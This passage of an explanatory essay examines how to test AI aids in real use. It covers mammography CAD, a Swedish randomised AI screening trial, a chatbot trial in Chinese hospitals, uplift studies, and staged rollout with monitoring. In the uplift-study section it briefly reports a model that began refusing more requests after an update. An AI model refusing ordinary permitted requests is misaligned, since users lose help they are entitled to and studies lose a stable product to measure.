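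The mix of cases may explain why the largest study did not find even a rise in cancers caught. A quarter of the women in the small study had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in the data from Lehman and colleagues. Roughly one mark in 20 was on a cancer in the small study, whereas in ordinary screening, according to NIH, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer the software marked. They probably gave each mark less attention than the volunteers did.

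CAD may have caused some misses. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on some visible abnormalities if the software had not marked them. Such misses would be omission errors. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. Radiologists may also have used CAD more often on difficult images.

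Some studies of everyday practice were negative, but AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes one in which a single reader caught more cancers with the software and recalled only slightly more women. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD's role in breast screening shifts from quantity to quality* (2005) reports that some long-time users saw detection rise sharply at first, then return to its old level.

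If the detection rate rises and then falls back, radiologists may have stopped heeding the marks, but the same pattern can occur with an aid that keeps working. In the first year, an effective aid helps radiologists find cancers that earlier screenings missed. Once that backlog is gone, the number found depends mostly on how many new cancers develop. The detection rate is therefore a poor measure of lasting benefit. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

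### The Swedish trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used interval cancers as their main outcome. They randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to either the usual reading by two radiologists or a reading supported by a modern AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

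| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which also reports that the AI procedure cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

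Interval cancers were 12% less common with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers set out to show that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse, and they did. The trial does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although some headlines implied that it did.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 65 extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. They raise the sensitivity whether or not they would have caused harm. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other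 group, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

Even on a cautious reading, one radiologist with an AI did at least as well as two radiologists for most women, with much less work. This result is far better than CAD's.

### Technology, procedure or test?

The technology did improve. CAD often marked spots on healthy images, whereas the Swedish AI could rank whole mammograms by risk well enough to select the ones that needed a second reader.

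The procedure also differed. American radiologists got marks on top of their usual work and had to judge which ones were right. In Sweden, the AI also sorted the scans to decide how to use the second reader's time, and that benefit didn't depend on anyone judging a mark correctly. Nearly all the gain in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues likewise came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. But every woman in the Swedish AI group got both the sorting and the highlighting, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A third group with sorting but no highlighting would have separated their effects.

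The difference in testing explains why Americans found out so late. Burhenne had studied selected images, while the Swedish researchers randomised women in a working programme, with the normal number of cancers and real consequences for mistakes. The Swedish trial was large and run in everyday conditions, so it is not an example of a small trial whose result held up in wide use. It also covered only one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The novices who followed so many wrong labels in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues might do less well with the same system.

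### A chatbot that left no trace in the notes

Trials in working hospitals can also test for overreliance, but it is hard to detect there. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Patients talked to it for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read in about 15 seconds. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with a helper or go without it. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who went without it.

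The researchers worried that the 111 specialists might simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions, so they trained a text classifier on a sample of 876 clinical notes to detect whether the patient had used the chatbot. The classifier did no better than a coin toss, which would score about 0.57 because about two-thirds of the sampled notes came from chatbot patients. Its F1 score, which combines the share of chatbot notes it found with the share of its chatbot guesses that were right, was also 0.57. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ detectably between the two groups either.

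This result makes it unlikely that the specialists copied the chatbot's content wholesale, or that they greatly changed how they write or how many tests they order. But Tao and colleagues go too far in calling it compelling evidence that the specialists didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content. If the chatbot wrongly suggests gastritis and the specialist agrees, the note looks like any other note about gastritis, and a classifier that never compares it with the chatbot's report can't detect the chatbot's influence.

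In a separate analysis, the researchers did compare the specialists' diagnoses with the chatbot's. They matched in 66.7% of cases and conflicted in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. So when specialists wrote a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's more than nine times in ten. The specialists may have followed the chatbot, or both may usually have been right. To find out, the researchers would have needed to generate chatbot reports for the control patients and withhold them from the specialists, as in the Spanish trial of a diagnostic assistant. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as a valuable feature.

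The researchers also had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying. A hospital that put the same text straight into the medical record could not assume the same result.

### What changes outside the trial

People who know that researchers are watching may check advice more carefully than usual, so a trial can underestimate overreliance. Expectations can also affect results. Patients who had used the chatbot rated communication with their doctor higher (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), but they knew that they had received something new, which may have influenced their ratings and is nearly impossible to hide in a chatbot trial.

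Failures are usually rarer in real use than in trials, so staff may be less prepared for them than participants who met many planted errors. But false alarms can be common in real use, and CAD produces so many that people may stop reacting to them.

Workload is a less obvious threat, because a successful aid can change it. Doctors in the chatbot trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors who did not take part. The researchers matched these doctors rather than randomising them, so other differences may have contributed. If a manager raises targets because the aid saves time, staff will have less time to check each case than they had in the trial. An organisation that plans to raise targets should run the trial at the higher target.

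### Models and users that won't stand still

Models also change. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes what people can do. Most of the interviewees' studies were randomised trials, and the median study had 110 participants. Many concerned dangerous uses, such as whether a language model helps people with biological weapons, but a hospital or benefits agency running a trial would face much the same practical difficulties.

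One researcher noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If every participant gets such an update on the same day, the comparison between people with and without the AI remains fair, but the product changes during the trial. Participants who finish before the update and those who start after it have tested different versions.

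Users also change. A novice may gain little from a chatbot at first but do much better after six months of practice. Keeping the control group from using AI is also getting harder, because ordinary software now includes it and anyone can open a chatbot at home. When members of the control group use AI, the measured benefit usually shrinks.

The interviewees suggested several remedies:

- Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed, labelled version of the model for the length of the study.
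- Researchers could measure participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance the groups on it, or train everyone to the same level.
- They could monitor the control group, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people admit to using AI and researchers can exclude their data.
- Companies that release a product in phases could let researchers use the staggered dates as a natural experiment.

These are practitioners' proposals, and Paskov and colleagues did not test whether they work. Fixing the model version makes the trial cleaner, but nobody may still be using that version by the time the result appears. One interviewee pointed out that people often want to know how well users will do in a few years, but the study can only show how well they do now. Researchers can partly allow for a newer model by recalculating their results with its predictions, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

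### A staged path

No single trial can address all these threats, but an organisation can address them in stages, exposing few people to harm until it knows more. The stopping rules below are suggestions, and an organisation should set its own numbers before it sees any results.

| Step | What it adds | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with planted errors | How often staff catch wrong advice | Staff decide worse with the aid than without it, after correction for the extra errors |
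| Silent running on live cases | The AI's accuracy on current cases | The AI makes clearly more errors than it did on old cases |
| Small supervised live trial | Use under real workload | Supervisors find serious errors caused by the advice, or staff have no time to check it |
| Randomised roll-out | Effects on results across many sites | The main outcome is clearly worse at sites with the aid |
| Monitoring | Rare failures and gradual change | Errors or overrides move outside the range seen in the roll-out |

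Tao and colleagues followed part of this path. In a simulation with 300 virtual patients, they compared their chatbot with a version that had received extra training on recordings of local consultations. The version with extra training failed to give a needed diagnosis for 30% of the patients, so they never used it with real patients. They then ran a pilot with 90 people and froze the model before the main trial.

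In silent running, the AI processes live cases but nobody who decides them sees its output. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example does this for 1,000 claims. An AI with a true error rate of 5% would make about 50 errors, and rarely more than 64, so a higher count should stop the project. Senior adjudicators would need to check every claim on which the officer and the AI disagree, and a random sample of the rest, since they can agree on a wrong answer. Silent running also shows how often officers reach the AI's wrong answer without seeing it, the baseline that the chatbot trial lacked.

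For the supervised trial, the agency might let ten officers use the aid on real claims while a senior colleague checks every refusal before it goes out. This trial should not include planted errors, because a claimant could lose money. In medicine, the reporting guideline for this step is DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022). It asks researchers to report how users learned to work with the system, how often they agreed with it, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and whether anyone modified the system during the study. These details help readers judge whether a larger trial would be safe and worthwhile. DECIDE-AI does not set a pass mark, so the hospital has to choose its own.

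Fenton's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* argued that society should withhold broad investment in a new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice. But a large study needs many sites to use the technology first. A randomised roll-out solves this problem by giving the technology to sites in random order, so that the sites still waiting serve as the comparison.

The United States could have done this with CAD. Fenton's team estimated that measuring the software's effect on sensitivity well would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. American facilities perform 38.8 million mammograms a year, so they do that many in roughly a week. Randomising whole facilities would have required more mammograms, and researchers would have had to wait a year to learn which women had cancer. Even so, Medicare could have made its higher payment in 2002 depend on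 facilities accepting a random starting date, and it might have had an answer within a few years.

Monitoring continues for as long as people use the aid. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told ecancer that programmes should continuously monitor how AI affects them, because its effects may vary by region and over time. Where it is ethical, keeping a few randomly chosen staff or sites working without the aid provides a useful comparison.

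### When a new model needs a new trial

Repeating all five steps after every update would be impractical. A sensible first check is to run the old and new versions on the same archived cases and compare which ones each gets wrong. If the recommendations are nearly identical and the screen looks the same, a short period of silent running should be enough.

A new version of the system should go through the trial even if it is as accurate as the old one, because it may make different errors. Suppose each version makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims, but only ten of those errors are the same. The new version then makes 40 errors that the old one did not, possibly on kinds of claim where officers have learned to trust the system. The agency should return to simulation and plant errors of the new kinds.

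The agency should also return to simulation if an aid that used to report only a finding starts to give reasons, rank its answers or recommend an action, because people may respond differently even if the model is no less accurate. It should do the same when it adds new kinds of staff or cases. If the supplier can change the model without telling its customers, the agency can't know which system its trial results apply to, so it should settle this in the contract before the first trial.
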